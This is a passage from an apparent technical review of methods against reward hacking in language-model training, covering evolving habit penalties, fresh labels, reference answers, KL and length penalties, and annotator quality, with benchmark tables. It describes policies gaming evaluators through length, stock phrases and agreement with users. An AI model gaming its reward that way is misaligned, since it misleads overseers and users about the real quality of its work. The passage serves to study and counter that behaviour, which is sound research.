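**Length and repetition.** The calculation by Singhal and colleagues measures how much of a score gain remains among outputs of similar length. A developer can do the same for win rates by comparing only outputs whose lengths are within 20 tokens of each other. Counting the most common opening words and phrases across prompts would have caught both "Okay" and "galactic". These counts take little enough compute to run on every batch, but they find only habits that a program can count.

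### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Evolving penalties** have the most direct evidence. Baldo and colleagues had GLM 5.2, a large open model, read 32 outputs every five training steps and look for habits that the evaluator seemed to reward. It wrote a description of each one, and a smaller model then checked every new output for the habits on the current list. The reward was

$$r(x,y) - 0.5\,k(x,y),$$

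where $k$ is the number of listed habits found in the output. The system dropped a habit from the list once the outputs no longer showed it.

| Reward | Counselling benchmark, best | Counselling, final | Story benchmark, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Evaluator with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and slowed the decline, so they did more than early stopping could have done. GLM 5.2 also judged the counselling benchmark, which could favour a model trained to avoid the habits it marked down. But another judge, Kimi-K3, also ranked the version with penalties higher, both at its peak and at the end. By the end of evaluator-only training, over 90% of the counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits the method had discovered, and the average was more than four per reply. With penalties,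 the average was below two.

The method takes effect only after a habit has appeared in several outputs, and it requires an extra judgement for every output. The experiments used scalar rewards. A developer who trains on win rates would need a penalty smaller than 0.5, because 0.5 is half the full range of a win rate.

One way to address the evaluator's shortcuts is to collect **fresh labels** on the policy's current outputs. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, labels gathered throughout training worked better than labels gathered only at the start. Baldo and colleagues had much less success with a one-time repair. They added about 15,000 pairs to an original set of about 30,000. Each new pair matched a high-scoring reply that had none of the known habits with a reply that had at least one. They then retrained the evaluator and started again with a new policy. The benchmark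 score again rose and then fell, and most of the habits that appeared were new.

The retrained evaluator was right on 78.6% of test pairs, compared with 78.5% for the original, so test accuracy again did not reveal the problem. The new labels came from an automatic rule that relied partly on the old evaluator's scores, and no person judged the pairs. The experiment is evidence against repairing an evaluator once from a list of known faults. It did not test whether regular human labels would keep the evaluator accurate as the policy changes. Those labels would still contain the readers' errors, including any preference for answers that agree with them.

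A reference answer gives the judge something to check an output against. Shi and colleagues' tests included pairs designed to mislead a judge, and references raised the average accuracy of their 11 judges on these pairs from 67.8% to 74.9%. They then had each of two models judge its own outputs, with and without a reference answer from DeepSeek-V3, and trained it on the best and worst of five outputs per prompt.

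| Model and benchmark | Judging without references | Judging with references |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | 67.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 53.8 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 65.1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 71.8 | 74.1 |

Both versions had first learned to imitate the reference answers, so the gains come from using references in the judging. But OpenAI models judged the benchmarks, and the training was a single round of DPO on pairs collected in advance, which gives a policy far less opportunity to find a judge's weaknesses than 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. So references have been shown to make a judge more accurate, but it is still only a reasonable guess that they help against reward hacking. They are most useful for facts, and in the Qwen model they helped much less with creative tasks than with code and mathematics.

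The KL penalty slows every change to the policy, good or bad. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policy showed similar reward hacking at each one. Singhal and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.04 to 0.12, which cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120. The share of the score gain that came from something other than length rose only from 2% to 15%, and the resulting model won 45% of comparisons against the one trained with the weaker penalty.

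The penalty is still worth having. Fu and colleagues got a better model by raising it. On RLCD, the length-only reward of Singhal and colleagues had a win rate of 64% with the penalty and 51% without it. The penalty limits how quickly a policy can reach extreme outputs, but the policy can still move steadily in a direction that the evaluator wrongly favours.

Length penalties target one known error but can introduce another. Singhal and colleagues found that penalising length often stopped training from working. It succeeded only on the RLCD dataset, where answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72 but won just 44% of comparisons with those from standard training. In a mathematics experiment by Li and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had only a 22% chance of solving a problem in four attempts when they added a reward for brevity to the reward for correctness. When only correct answers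 earned credit for brevity, the chance was 58%, and answers were still 44% shorter than with a reward for correctness alone. A developer training on comparisons could similarly count brevity only when the judge finds two summaries equally good.

**Better human judgements** are the only item here that addresses the readers' own errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting a more representative group of annotators and checking the data for cases in which the user was wrong, so that agreement with the user doesn't win too often in those cases. They base this on differences between the three datasets, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses. The suggestion is plausible, but these differences can't show how much training on the corrected data would improve a model.
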